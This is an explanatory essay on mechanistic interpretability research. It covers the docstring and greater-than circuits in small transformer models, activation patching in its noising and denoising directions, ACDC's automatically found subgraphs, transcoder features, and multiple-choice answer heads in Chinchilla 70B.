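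They did this at two levels of detail. First they overwrote the whole residual stream at one position between two layers, to find which positions held information the model still used at that depth. If the information was at a different position one layer later, an attention head in between must have moved it. They then overwrote the outputs of individual heads at individual positions to find the head responsible, and checked its attention pattern to see where it had read from.

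The residual-stream results, with layers numbered from zero, were as follows. Each cell gives the position where overwriting did the most damage.

| Replaced words | Before layer 0 | Before layer 1 | Before layer 2 | Before layer 3 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `files` in the definition | `files` | `files` | `files` | `files` | last `:param` |
| `load` and `size` in the definition | `size` | `size` | the comma after `size` | `files` | last `:param` |
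| `load` and `size` in the docstring | `size` | `size` | last `:param` | last `:param` | last `:param` |

The identity of the answer token, `files`, stays at its original position until layer 3, which moves it to the last `:param`, where the model makes its prediction. Head patching identified heads 3.0 and 3.6, which Heimersheim and Janiak called argument mover heads. They resemble the name movers in GPT-2 Small. From the last `:param`, both heads attend to all the argument names, but about twice as much to `files` as to the others. This weak preference is consistent with the low average logit difference.

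The argument movers must somehow distinguish `files` from the other arguments. When random words replaced `load` and `size` in the definition, nearly all the damage came from losing `size`. Information about `size` moved to the following comma in layer 1 and from there to `files` in layer 2, although the original position of `size` still mattered somewhat before layer 2. After that, the residual stream at `size` still contains the word, but the later layers no longer depend on reading it there.

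Head patching identified one head for each move. Head 1.4 attends from the comma to `size` and writes to the comma, and head 2.0 attends from `files` to the comma and writes to `files`. Heimersheim and Janiak called them "fuzzy" previous-token heads because they behave like previous-token heads but spread their attention over the last few tokens and sometimes the current one.

The model did not use `load` in the docstring, but it did need `size`. In layer 1, head 1.4 again moved the information, this time straight to the last `:param`. From there it attends to `size`, the word that followed the previous `:param`, as an induction head does. In a separate experiment that replaced the second `:param`, Heimersheim and Janiak identified head 0.2 as the likely previous-token head behind this induction, but they were less confident about it.

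Together, these findings give the following account:

1. In the definition, heads 1.4 and 2.0 carry the name `size` via the comma to `files`. The position of `files` now has a record of the argument before it.
2. In the docstring, head 1.4 copies `size`, the argument documented last, to the last `:param`.
3. The argument movers look from the last `:param` for the argument whose record matches `size`. They find `files` and copy it to the output.

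This is the matching algorithm of an ordinary induction head, applied to a comma-separated list. Corrupting the two occurrences of `size` separately made this account possible, because it showed which occurrence each head's output depended on. The patching did not show how the two records combine in layer 3. Heimersheim and Janiak inferred from the heads' behaviour that the argument movers use the docstring record in their queries and the definition record in their keys.

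### One head with two functions

Head 1.4 appears twice in this account, with different roles. The patching results could not rule out that it was an induction head in both places, so Heimersheim and Janiak built short prompts in which the two roles predict different attention. Each prompt had a start-of-text marker, a special token, three different random words, and the special token again. A pure induction head would attend from the repeated special token to the first random word, while a pure previous-token head would attend to the last.

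Head 1.4's behavior depended on the special token. With `param`, or with a line break and six spaces (which plays a similar role in another docstring style), it behaved like an induction head. With a comma, it attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it, and it behaved similarly with an equals sign. With most ordinary words, such as "lemon" or "oil", it attended only to the start-of-text marker, which Heimersheim and Janiak interpret as the head being inactive.

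The current token does not fully determine the head's behaviour either. The head seemed to switch from previous-token behaviour to induction when an equals sign replaced the last of the three words between two commas. This switch may help with default values, as in `size=None, files="/home"`, where the token before the comma is not an argument name. How the head's weights produce the switch remained an open question.

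A label for a head's role may therefore hold only at a particular place in the text. An analyst who had studied head 1.4 only in the docstring would have called it an induction head, and so would have predicted the wrong attention at the comma.

### Position from the causal mask

A second puzzle was why head 1.4 attends much more to `size` than to `load` in the docstring. Both words follow a `:param`, so simple induction would give them equal attention. To favor `size`, the head needs information about which line is more recent.

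Heimersheim and Janiak tested the obvious source, the positional embeddings, which are vectors that encode each token's position. They swapped the positional embeddings of `load` and `size` before head 1.4 received them, and the head's attention hardly changed. Swapping those of the whole line, or correcting for positional information that layer 0 might have passed on, gave similar results.

The other possible source is the causal mask, the rule that a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. A head that scores all tokens about equally has to divide its attention among more of them the further it is into the text. Head 0.4 behaves roughly like this, with its largest share going to the start-of-text marker. In a simplified version, where the marker's score is higher than all the others by $a$ and the others are equal, the marker's share at position $i$ is

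$$A_{i,1}=\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+i-1}.$$

If $e^a$ is 10, for example, the share is 34% at position 20 and 20% at position 40. The head's output therefore changes steadily along the text, and a later head can use it to tell which of two tokens came first.

To test this, Heimersheim and Janiak swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at `load` and `size`. Head 1.4 then attended more to `load`. This is strong evidence because the two explanations predicted different results, and because they tried each swap alone as well as both together. However, it only concerns how head 1.4 selects between the two lines, not how it finds them.

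Two other heads had supporting roles. Head 0.5 showed up in most of the patching plots, and overwriting it changed the logit difference by up to 1.1. Almost all it does is transform each token's own embedding, since the logit difference fell by less than 0.1 when the researchers forced it to attend only to the current token. It had at first looked like a duplicate-token head. Head 1.2 seems to reduce the argument movers' attention to names in the docstring, which makes the wrong answer `size` less likely, but this effect was small, about 0.12.

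### What patching can miss

Heads 0.2 and 0.4 are essential to the explanation, but neither appeared in the main patching plots because all three corruptions changed only argument names. Head 0.2 records that a `:param` came before, and head 0.4 supplies position. This information is the same in the original and corrupted prompts, so patching either head replaced its output with a nearly identical one. Heimersheim and Janiak inferred that both heads were needed from their hypotheses about other components. Induction requires a previous-token head, which led them to head 0.2, and they couldn't explain the preference for the later line without head 0.4.

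The choice of replacement words can also mislead. In the discussion below their post, the researchers described replacing `param` with `arg`, assuming the two were equivalent. But the model treats `param` specially, and head 0.2's attention pattern differs for certain tokens, so the comparison mixed the effect of losing the repeated marker with the effect of losing a special word. The researchers recommend replacing words with others of the same kind, and note that the model also treats `self` differently from ordinary argument names.

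The direction of patching also matters. Heimersheim and Janiak mostly patched from the corrupted prompt into the original run, which is called noising. The reverse is called denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference using a component that depends on two others. In an AND-type circuit it needs both of them, and in an OR-type circuit either one is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type, ADDER, in which each input contributes separately.

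| Type | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | breaks the behaviour | has no effect |
| OR | has no effect | restores the behaviour |
| ADDER | weakens the behaviour | partly restores it |

The match in the docstring circuit is AND-type, because the argument movers need `size` both in the record at `files` and at the last `:param`. Suppose a corrupted prompt has random names in both the definition and the docstring. Restoring only head 1.4's output at the last `:param` would give the argument movers a name that matches nothing in the definition, so an analyst who used only denoising might conclude that the head was irrelevant. Noising the head breaks the match, which reveals its role. If only the docstring names were random, denoising the head could work, because the record in the definition would still be intact. Heimersheim and Janiak ran nearly all their experiments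 in both directions, noising and denoising, and published the plots that contained all the information.

Noising can miss backup heads, because noising one of two interchangeable heads has little effect. The two argument movers also do the same job in parallel, but noising detected both, so they behave more like an ADDER.

Chen and colleagues used this asymmetry to sort the edges of a circuit. They ran discovery algorithms in both directions and classified edges as AND if only noising found them, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. On the IOI task, the AND inputs to a component usually came from heads with different roles, and the OR inputs almost always came from heads with the same role. An analyst can therefore use edge types as a hint about function, which a plain list of edges doesn't provide. The sorting works only if the two searches return about the same number of edges.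 Otherwise, some ADDER edges are misclassified. They tested the method on three tasks in GPT-2 Small, which did not include the docstring task.

### What the final accuracy figures show

To check whether the heads they had found were enough, Heimersheim and Janiak kept eight of them (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6) and patched all the others with outputs from corrupted prompts.

| Heads left intact | Right argument chosen |
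|---|---|
| None (chance) | 17% |
| The eight heads | 42% |
| The eight heads and 1.0 | 48% |
| The eight heads and 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| Full model | 56% |
| Full model without 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The eight heads clearly do part of the task, since they recover 25 of the 39 percentage points between chance and the full model. But the full model is a poor standard for completeness because, as the last row shows, heads 0.0 and 2.2 lower its accuracy by 16 points. A circuit that omits these two heads can match the full model even if it also lacks some helpful heads, because the two omissions offset each other. The eleven heads' 58% accuracy therefore does not mean that they explain everything the model does. Measured against the 72% the model reaches without heads 0.0 and 2.2, the eight heads recover 25 of 55 points, or 45%, consistent with the researchers' summary that the circuit recovers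 up to half of the model's performance.

The explanation also does not fully account for the eleven heads. Head 1.0 resembles a fuzzy previous-token head, and head 2.3 attends to all the definition arguments about equally. Both seemed to matter only after the researchers ablated most of the model. The researchers did not understand what head 0.1 does. Adding the three heads raised accuracy by 16 points without adding a step to the algorithm. Heimersheim and Nanda call the problem of harmful heads unsolved. KL divergence penalizes deviations in either direction, but it also registers prediction changes unrelated to the task.

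Most importantly, the check tested the list of heads, not the account of what they do. It left every connection among the eight heads open at every position in the text, including connections the explanation doesn't use. Heimersheim and Janiak had no software for closing these extra connections. Conmy and colleagues later closed them, keeping only the 37 edges the explanation calls for. The average logit difference was then −1.6, compared with −0.62 for the eight heads with all their connections and +0.48 for the full model. With only the explanation's routes, then, some wrong argument scores higher than the right one on average. The experiments on individual heads remain valid, but the model evidently uses other routes as well.

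Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the score also depends on the method used to ablate the rest of the model. When they ablated individual edges, the docstring circuit scored much higher with average activations as replacements than with activations from a corrupted prompt. It scored low when they restricted the heads to the positions named in the explanation, which suggests that the same heads also contribute significantly at other positions. The probability of the right answer also varied widely between prompts, so an average can hide many prompts on which the circuit fails.

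A set of statistical tests gave a mixed verdict. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked three questions about the circuit:

- **Equivalence:** do the circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often? They do not.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, is the performance of the remainder unrelated to that of the full model? It is not, so some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit.
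- **Minimality:** does removing any edge matter more than removing an irrelevant edge added at random? The circuit passed this test. It was an easy one here, because the random edges had almost no effect, and a few of the circuit's own edges could still go without loss.

The circuit was also more faithful than random circuits containing up to 30% of the model. This rules out luck as the reason for its performance, but it does not show that the explanation is complete.

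### ACDC on the same task

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the altered prompts, whose corrupted versions had random names in both the definition and the docstring. At a threshold of 0.095, it returned a subgraph of 34 edges that included five of the eight heads: 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. ACDC missed heads 0.2 and 0.4, as the manual patching plots had, because the corrupted prompts didn't change what these heads write. It also missed head 1.2 at this threshold but found it in larger subgraphs. ACDC did return head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak had added only because it raised accuracy, and showed for the first time which heads 1.0 connects to.

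The table compares the subgraphs (a lower KL divergence is better).

| Subgraph | Edges | KL divergence | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Eight heads, all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Edges in the manual explanation | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, threshold 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, logit difference, threshold 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
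| ACDC, KL divergence, threshold 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The smallest ACDC subgraph closely resembles the manual circuit and performs about as badly. ACDC's 98-edge subgraph did better than the eight heads on both measures, with 79% fewer edges. ACDC was therefore better than the manual search at finding a compact subgraph that does the task. The 258-edge subgraph exceeded the full model's logit difference, so here too a high score doesn't guarantee that the subgraph is complete.

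Across thresholds, ACDC separated the manual circuit's edges from the rest better on this task than on IOI. The area under the curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, was 0.98 for the docstring task and 0.87 for IOI. The comparison favoured ACDC somewhat because its prompts and corruptions came from the manual study, which had already excluded line counting and inhibition, and because Heimersheim was an author of both papers. The result also depended on replacing removed activations with corrupted ones. With zeros instead, the threshold that had given 98 edges gave 177, and the average logit difference fell to −2.9.

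Because the corrupted prompts changed both occurrences of `size` at once, an edge in ACDC's output could carry the name from the definition, the name from the docstring, or both. Running ACDC once for each of the three corruptions and comparing the graphs would recover some of the information about which name each edge carries. But the graphs would not show that head 1.4 attends to the start of the text after an ordinary word, or that it gets its positional information from head 0.4.

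## Greater-than and gendered pronouns: what people made of automatically found subgraphs

For IOI and docstrings, researchers had a manual explanation before they tested ACDC against it. For gendered pronouns, Mathwin and Corlouer (2023), in *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*, ran ACDC first, during a weekend hackathon, and then tried to explain the subgraph it returned.

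### The gendered-pronoun subgraph

Given "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", GPT-2 Small predicts "he". The corrupted prompts removed the name, as in "That person is a really great friend, isn't". In an appendix, Conmy and colleagues describe the subgraph that ACDC found from 100 such prompts at a threshold of 0.05. Unlike their docstring graph, this one had separate nodes for several places in the sentence, including the name and the word "is". The main flow of information had three steps:

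1. At the name, head 0.4 and MLP 0 process the name's embedding and pass the result on through further MLP layers. MLPs 3 and 5 matter most at this position.
2. At "is", heads 4.3 and 6.0 bring in information from the name, and MLP 7 processes it.
3. At the end of the prompt, heads 9.7 and 10.9 read from "is" and write the pronoun to the output. MLPs 10 and 11 have the largest direct effects on the answer.

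Surprisingly, the late heads read the gender information at "is", a word with no gender, rather than at the name. MLP 7 at "is" had more incoming edges than any other node in the graph. Conmy and colleagues call this an early example of the "summarization motif", in which a model collects information at an intermediate token for later use.

Mathwin and Corlouer checked the route in two ways. With nothing ablated, the heads attended where the subgraph implied: head 0.4 to the name itself, heads 4.3 and 6.0 from "is" back to the name, and heads 9.7 and 10.9 to "is". They also used path patching on the intermediate nodes, which gave further evidence that the route through "is" matters.

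These checks support the route, but they don't establish what the MLP layers compute along it. The edges are consistent with the early layers computing the gender at the name and MLP 7 passing it on, but also with MLP 7 computing the gender itself from a description of the name.

The choice of corrupted prompt widens the gap, because "That person" removes both the name's gender and the name itself. One of the hackathon's judges would have used a name of the opposite gender, and guessed that much of the circuit only detects that a name came earlier and a pronoun comes next. The judge was also surprised that information from the name affected the keys at "is", which help determine whether later heads attend there. That would fit a grammatical function better than a gender lookup, but the question remained open.

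A subgraph can be useful even if nobody has explained how it works. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), for example, used ACDC and two other methods to locate gender bias in GPT-2 Small so that they could change the behaviour.

### Greater-than: how the start year reaches the late layers

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, produced a much fuller explanation, by hand, of how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a valid answer. The prompts combined 120 nouns with start years from the 1100s to the 1700s. If $Y$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ the probability of end year $y$, the main metric was the probability difference,

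$$\sum_{y>Y}p_y-\sum_{y\le Y}p_y.$$

GPT-2 Small scored 81.7% on average, and its top answer was always valid. The task depends on how a model splits years into tokens. GPT-2 Small splits 1732 into "17" and "32", whereas Llama-3-8B uses a three-digit token and a one-digit token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B scored 0% on these prompts because of this split.

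For the comparison prompts, Hanna and colleagues replaced the last two digits of the start year, such as 32, with 01. A component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 then does so for years after 01, including many wrong ones, so patching it makes the output noticeably worse. Path patching to the logits identified MLPs 8 to 11 and attention head 9.1. MLPs can't read from other positions, so they had to get the start year from other components. Path patching into the MLPs identified head 9.1 again and six more heads in layers 5 to 8.

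To find out what each component contributes, Hanna and colleagues multiplied its output by the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. This technique, the logit lens, shows which tokens the component raises or lowers. The heads attended to the start year and raised it more than any other token in the vocabulary. The start year would be a wrong answer if it went straight to the output, so they concluded that the heads pass it to later layers for comparison.

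The MLP layers differed from each other. The last two columns show how much performance dropped after patching each layer's direct route to the logits or its routes through later MLPs.

| Layer | Effect on end years | Direct route patched | Indirect routes patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | no greater-than pattern, only a band along the start year | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | raises the years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
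| MLP 10 | raises the years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | raises roughly the first 50 years after the start year | no figure given | no later MLP |

MLPs 9 to 11 therefore do the comparison together, and MLP 8 mainly prepares their input. The later paper *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* labels all four layers "greater-than computer" and describes them all as directly raising the later years, which is wrong for MLP 8.

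When only the circuit's routes received the real start year and everything else received 01, the probability difference was still 72.7%. When the inputs were swapped, it was −36.6%. The circuit is therefore nearly sufficient for these prompts, and it is also necessary. It is less clear why the heads attend to the start year, because Hanna and colleagues left the components that feed the heads' queries out of their analysis.

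### Inside MLP 10

To find out how the three layers compare years, Hanna and colleagues first looked at how the layers' inputs represent them. In a two-dimensional projection, the start years lay in order around a curve, which suggested that the model might use this ordering to make the comparison. But they found little evidence that it does. Removing those dimensions hardly changed performance, and erasing all the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs only lowered the probability difference from 81.7% to 64.7%.

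They had more success with individual neurons, the units inside an MLP layer. MLP 10 has 3,072 of them, and path patching showed that most have almost no effect on this task. Each neuron writes a fixed pattern to the logits, and its activation only sets the strength of that pattern. For start year $Y$ and end year $y$, the layer's contribution to the logit is therefore roughly

$$\sum_n a_n(Y)\,w_n(y),$$

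where $a_n(Y)$ is neuron $n$'s activation and $w_n(y)$ its fixed effect on end year $y$.

No single neuron can compute greater-than in this way. For the start year 1732, the layer should raise both 40 and 60, but for 1750 it should raise 60 and lower 40, and one neuron's fixed pattern can't do both. Two neurons could, if one were active for early start years and raised both numbers, and the other were active for later start years and raised 60 relative to 40.

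The real neurons are similarly uneven. The fourth most important one raises later years whatever the start year. The third does nothing for start years between about 10 and 50. The tenth lowers every end year when the start year is in about the last ten years of the century. The sum of the top ten is a rough version of greater-than, and the sum of the top 100 or 200 is much sharper. Because the logit lens ignores a normalization step, the researchers repeated the neuron analysis with path patching and got the same patterns.

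### Prompts that activate the circuit wrongly

Hanna and colleagues then tested whether the circuit compares numbers in general. It worked well on "The price of that watch ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17", recovering 88.9% of the model's performance. On a rising list of years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised that figure.

The greater-than circuit also becomes active where it should not. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 Small still predicts years after 32, using the same circuit. The circuit would have produced a correct answer for "1732 is smaller than 17", but there the model uses other components and repeats 32.

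The circuit could be a lookup table, in which the heads deliver a year and the MLP layers make the end years they have memorized for it more likely, or it could reflect some general knowledge of number order. Hanna and colleagues thought it was something in between. The model's failures on "smaller than" are evidence against a general mechanism, but it recognizes many different situations that call for a larger number.

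### What ACDC's recovery saved

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on 100 of these prompts. At a threshold of 0.01585, it kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the manual circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. One path ran from MLP 0 through the middle-layer heads to the late MLPs.

ACDC would have saved Hanna and colleagues most of their path patching, since it did the equivalent in a single run. They had worked backwards in rounds, from the logits to MLP 11 and then to MLPs 10, 9 and 8, choosing the next target each time, before tracing the inputs to the attention heads.

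However, the manual study had already supplied the prompts, the 01 replacements, the metric and the circuit used to check ACDC's result. That circuit was less exact than "all found by hand" suggests. Conmy and colleagues encoded it as 262 edges, so ACDC returned about a quarter of it. They had also simplified the part that feeds the heads' queries, because a full version would have made up more than half of the circuit.

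An analyst with only the 68 edges would know that some middle-layer heads feed some late MLPs. Experiments that ACDC does not run revealed what those edges carry (the start year), how the MLPs divide the work, what patterns the neurons follow, and what mistakes occur on reversed prompts. In the pronoun study, the route is fairly well supported, but the computation along it remains a guess because nobody has done such experiments yet.

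### Transcoder features for the same task

Individual neurons are hard to use in an explanation because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A transcoder replaces an MLP layer and is trained to reproduce the layer's output with only a few units active at a time. These units are called features, and ideally each stands for one concept.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used a transcoder to study MLP 10 in the greater-than task, with 100 prompts covering the start years 1700 to 1799. It confirmed the route through head 9.1. The three features whose activations varied most across the prompts each responded to a range of start years and boosted predictions of the years that followed. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while matching them took many more neurons. But the transcoder never reached the full model's score, and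 adding its 24th feature made performance worse because that feature boosted all years equally.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small. Each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. Goodfire built an attribution graph for a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The graph estimates how the active features influence each other and the output. For each of the ten highest-scoring answers, the researchers took the 16 most influential features and selected the clearest or most interesting by hand. They then varied the start year and measured which end years each feature raised.

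| Feature | Start years that activate it | End years it raises |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | nearly all | above about 60 |
| 407684 | nearly all | above about 15 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | around 11 |
| 402486 | below 27 | low years, including wrong ones |
| 399423 | odd years | even years |

The general "larger number" features barely depend on the start year, so feature 425104 raises 62 even after 1790. The narrow ones look like entries in a lookup table. Feature 399423, the parity detector, seems unrelated to greater-than. In ordinary text it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons", and Goodfire interprets it as a general representation of opposites.

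### How far the two accounts conflict

The accounts agree on the broad flow of information. In Goodfire's graph, too, features that start at "11" feed into later features at the final position, which make larger numbers more likely.

The two studies also differ less on the details than Goodfire suggests. Goodfire describes the manual study's top neurons as showing clear greater-than behaviour, and contrasts them with features that ignore the start year or respond to only a few start years. But Hanna and colleagues found that no neuron computes greater-than alone. Their fourth neuron favours later years whatever the start year, much like feature 425104, and their third is active only for some start years. In both studies, greater-than behaviour comes from adding together the effects of parts that are each crude. *Beyond Components* (2025) also splits attention head 9.1 into smaller directions,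 several of which attend to the start year.

The parity detector may have turned up in only one of the two studies because they measured different things. After 1711, both 20 and 21 are valid. A feature that moves probability from 21 to 20 leaves the probability difference unchanged, so it would hardly have shown up in the manual study. Goodfire ranked features by their influence on individual answers, and this one came sixth for "20". It could help GPT-2 Small choose among valid years without helping it rule out invalid ones.

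The narrow features are harder to accept as a description of GPT-2 Small. Choosing features from a prompt about 1711 favours any that respond specifically to 11, and Goodfire acknowledges that combining many prompts might have given a cleaner circuit. The transcoder's training also favours narrow features, because it penalizes the number of features active at once, and having a separate feature for each small range of years keeps that number low. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from several laboratories that included Hanna and some of the Goodfire researchers, consider this the likely reason for the narrowness. They add that transcoders can "shatter" an ordered representation into separate pieces, as seems to happen with addition. An attribution graph is also an execution trace, a record of how the model handled one input, so it can't by itself establish the algorithm for all start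 years.

Labels for these features also depend on which evidence an analyst uses. Feature 349410 responds only to 11 in the year prompts, but in ordinary text it is active before many different numbers under 30. Feature 425104 shows the opposite mismatch, since its examples from ordinary text look like real comparisons with earlier years. Goodfire could not explain either discrepancy.

Evidence from other models is another reason for caution. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that some features closely copy a single neuron of the original model. Between two training runs with about 32,000 features each, roughly 94% of these neuron-like features reappeared, compared with about 9% of the others. The others also matched the original layer's computation poorly. None of the 13 was a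 cross-layer transcoder or built for GPT-2 Small, so the result doesn't show which of Goodfire's features are artefacts.

The narrow features therefore aren't enough to tell whether GPT-2 Small uses a lookup table. An analyst could retrain the cross-layer transcoder and check whether the same features appear again. The analyst could also remove the parity detector's direction from GPT-2 Small's own activations and measure whether even years become less likely after odd ones. Goodfire didn't report running either test.

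## Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla 70B: a hypothesis that held only in part

The worked explanations so far come mostly from GPT-2 Small and smaller models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried the same manual methods on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 Small. They wanted to know whether they could still find the relevant components and understand the information those components pass on well enough to predict what happens on new prompts. They found the components without much trouble, but their prediction was only partly right.

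### From the right text to the right letter

The task came from MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school biology to accounting. Each prompt gives a question and four options labelled (A) to (D), and ends with "Answer: (". The model has to work out which option is right and then produce its letter. Smaller versions of Chinchilla mostly fail at producing the letter, as their accuracy shows (guessing would give 25%):

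| Model size | Scored by letter | Scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model encodes some of the answers but can't turn them into letters. Lieberum and colleagues confirmed this with questions that need no knowledge, such as which option matches the word fragment "concent". Only the largest model did better than chance. The smaller ones spread their probability evenly over the four letters, so they had learned to answer with a letter without learning how to choose the right one.

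The researchers therefore studied only how Chinchilla gets from the text of the right answer to its letter, leaving aside how it determines which answer is right. They used only six MMLU topics, on which the model did particularly well.

### Finding the output components

Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 attention heads, or 5,120 heads. To avoid a separate run for each component, Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each one adds directly to the logit of the correct letter, minus the average it adds to the logits of all four letters. If a head adds 3 to "A" and 1 to each of the others, the average is 1.5, so its net direct effect on "A" is also 1.5. Like the docstring metric, this measure can't show how the model determines that a letter should come next.

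Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect. This figure leaves out components with negative effects, and it doesn't measure how much of the model's performance the 45 explain. The researchers got better evidence that they had found the right set when they replaced the activations of all 45 with those from a prompt with a different correct answer, and the model's output mostly followed that prompt.

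Lieberum and colleagues also patched each component alone to measure its total effect, which includes its effect through later components. The two measures agreed only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, possibly because later layers weaken logits that are too strong. On prompts where the answer was B, almost every component had a negative total effect, and they could not explain why. Compensation like that of the backup heads in the IOI circuit may have distorted these results. They had considered using total effects to remove false positives from the list, but decided against it.

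### What the attention patterns suggested

To see what the heads read, the researchers multiplied each attention weight by the size of the value vector at that position, because a head that attends strongly to a near-zero value copies almost nothing. The heads fell into four rough groups:

- **Correct letter heads** attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option.
- **Single letter heads** mostly attend to one fixed letter, whichever option is right.
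- **Uniform heads** attend to all four letters about equally.
- **Amplification heads** attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen information that is already there.

Most of the MLP layers were also specialized. They helped strongly with one or two letters, but had little effect on the others or even did some harm. The correct letter heads looked most like a general method for choosing an answer, so the rest of the study focused on them.

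Their attention pattern is evidence about the order of the computation. Each letter comes before its option's text, so under the causal mask the position of "C" can't contain any information about the text of option C. A head that attends to "C" is therefore probably looking up the letter of an answer that the model has already chosen. However, the position of "C" could contain the information that A and B were wrong, and one head's attention pattern looked compatible with such a process of elimination.

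Path patching into the correct letter heads' queries showed where the choice might come from. Several earlier heads mattered, including head 24.18, which had a small direct effect but a very large total one. This head and two others attend from the end of the prompt to the end of the right option's text, and the researchers called them content gatherers. For a question about the colour of a banana, with "yellow" as option C, the provisional account was:

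1. The content gatherers attend to the end of "yellow" and write something at the last token that identifies this option.
2. The correct letter heads use it in their queries and attend to "C".
3. They copy "C" to the output.

The account does not specify what the content gatherers write. Their output could mean "the third option", "the option labelled C" or "the option at this place in the text".

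### Compressing queries and keys to three dimensions

In Chinchilla, each attention head's queries and keys are vectors of 128 numbers. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to know how much of the information in these vectors the correct letter heads need to tell the options apart. They used singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so an analyst can keep a few and discard the rest.

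They collected each head's queries at the last token and its keys at the four letters, over 1,024 prompts. They then split every vector into the average over all prompts and the deviation from it, which divides the attention score into four terms:

$$q\cdot k=\bar q\cdot\bar k+\delta_q\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot\delta_k+\delta_q\cdot\delta_k.$$

The first two terms are the same for all four letters. The third would matter if the keys encoded which option was right and a fixed query detected it, but this term carried almost no information about the right answer. These heads therefore rely mainly on the last term, matching a query that depends on the question to one of four different keys.

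Three directions captured about 65% to 80% of the variation in the queries and keys. When the researchers computed attention using only these three directions instead of all 128 dimensions, the heads did as well as before on ordinary MMLU prompts. In a three-dimensional plot for one typical head, the keys formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query for each answer pointed towards the matching corner. The queries were more spread out, perhaps because the model was sometimes unsure of the answer.

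Here is an idealized version with invented numbers:

| Option | Key | Score with the query $(-1,1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | $(1,1,1)$ | −1 |
| B | $(1,-1,-1)$ | −1 |
| C | $(-1,1,-1)$ | 3 |
| D | $(-1,-1,1)$ | −1 |

Ignoring all other tokens, the head would place 95% of its attention on C.

Any four points fit in three dimensions once their average is subtracted, so the number three is not very surprising. It is more informative that the queries varied along the same three directions as the keys, and that discarding the other directions did no harm. But the compression doesn't show what the four clusters represent. In every ordinary prompt the third option is also labelled C, so the clusters could represent positions in the list or particular letters.

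### Testing the role on altered prompts

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list". If so, the same dimensions should still work on other kinds of prompt, such as one where the third option is labelled B. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more study of how models change during training, recommends tests that keep the supposed mechanism intact but break competing shortcuts. Random labels provide such a test because the options stay in order but "third" is no longer linked to "C".

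For each test, the researchers computed the attention of the correct letter heads on one prompt and inserted it into a run on another, once using the full queries and keys and once using only the three dimensions found on ordinary prompts. They then measured the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the first prompt's right answer. In both versions they left the heads' values uncompressed, because the compressed values encoded the specific letters A to D and worked badly with other labels.

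| Change to the prompt | Result with three dimensions |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | no significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | no significant difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B, P | recovered one third to half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | heads seemed not to contribute |

If the "Nth item" hypothesis were fully right, the compressed and full versions would have given the same loss with random letters, as they did with A to D. If the three dimensions encoded only the identities of A to D, the compressed version should have recovered nothing. The result was in between, so the paper calls the hypothesis a partial explanation. Some of what the dimensions encode applies to other letters, and some is specific to A, B, C and D.

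With random letters, the keys and queries pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter, which may explain how the heads' attention weakens. In the example above, halving the lengths of the query and the keys would reduce the scores to 0.75 for C and −0.25 for the others. The head would still attend most to C, the correct option, but its attention there would fall from 95% to 48%.

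It remained unclear whether the dimensions combine an item's place in the list with the identity of its letter, or encode only its place, but more strongly for A to D because the model saw so many lists with those labels in training. Lieberum and colleagues could partly rule out the use of text positions by the heads, since they had transferred attention between prompts of different lengths without loss.

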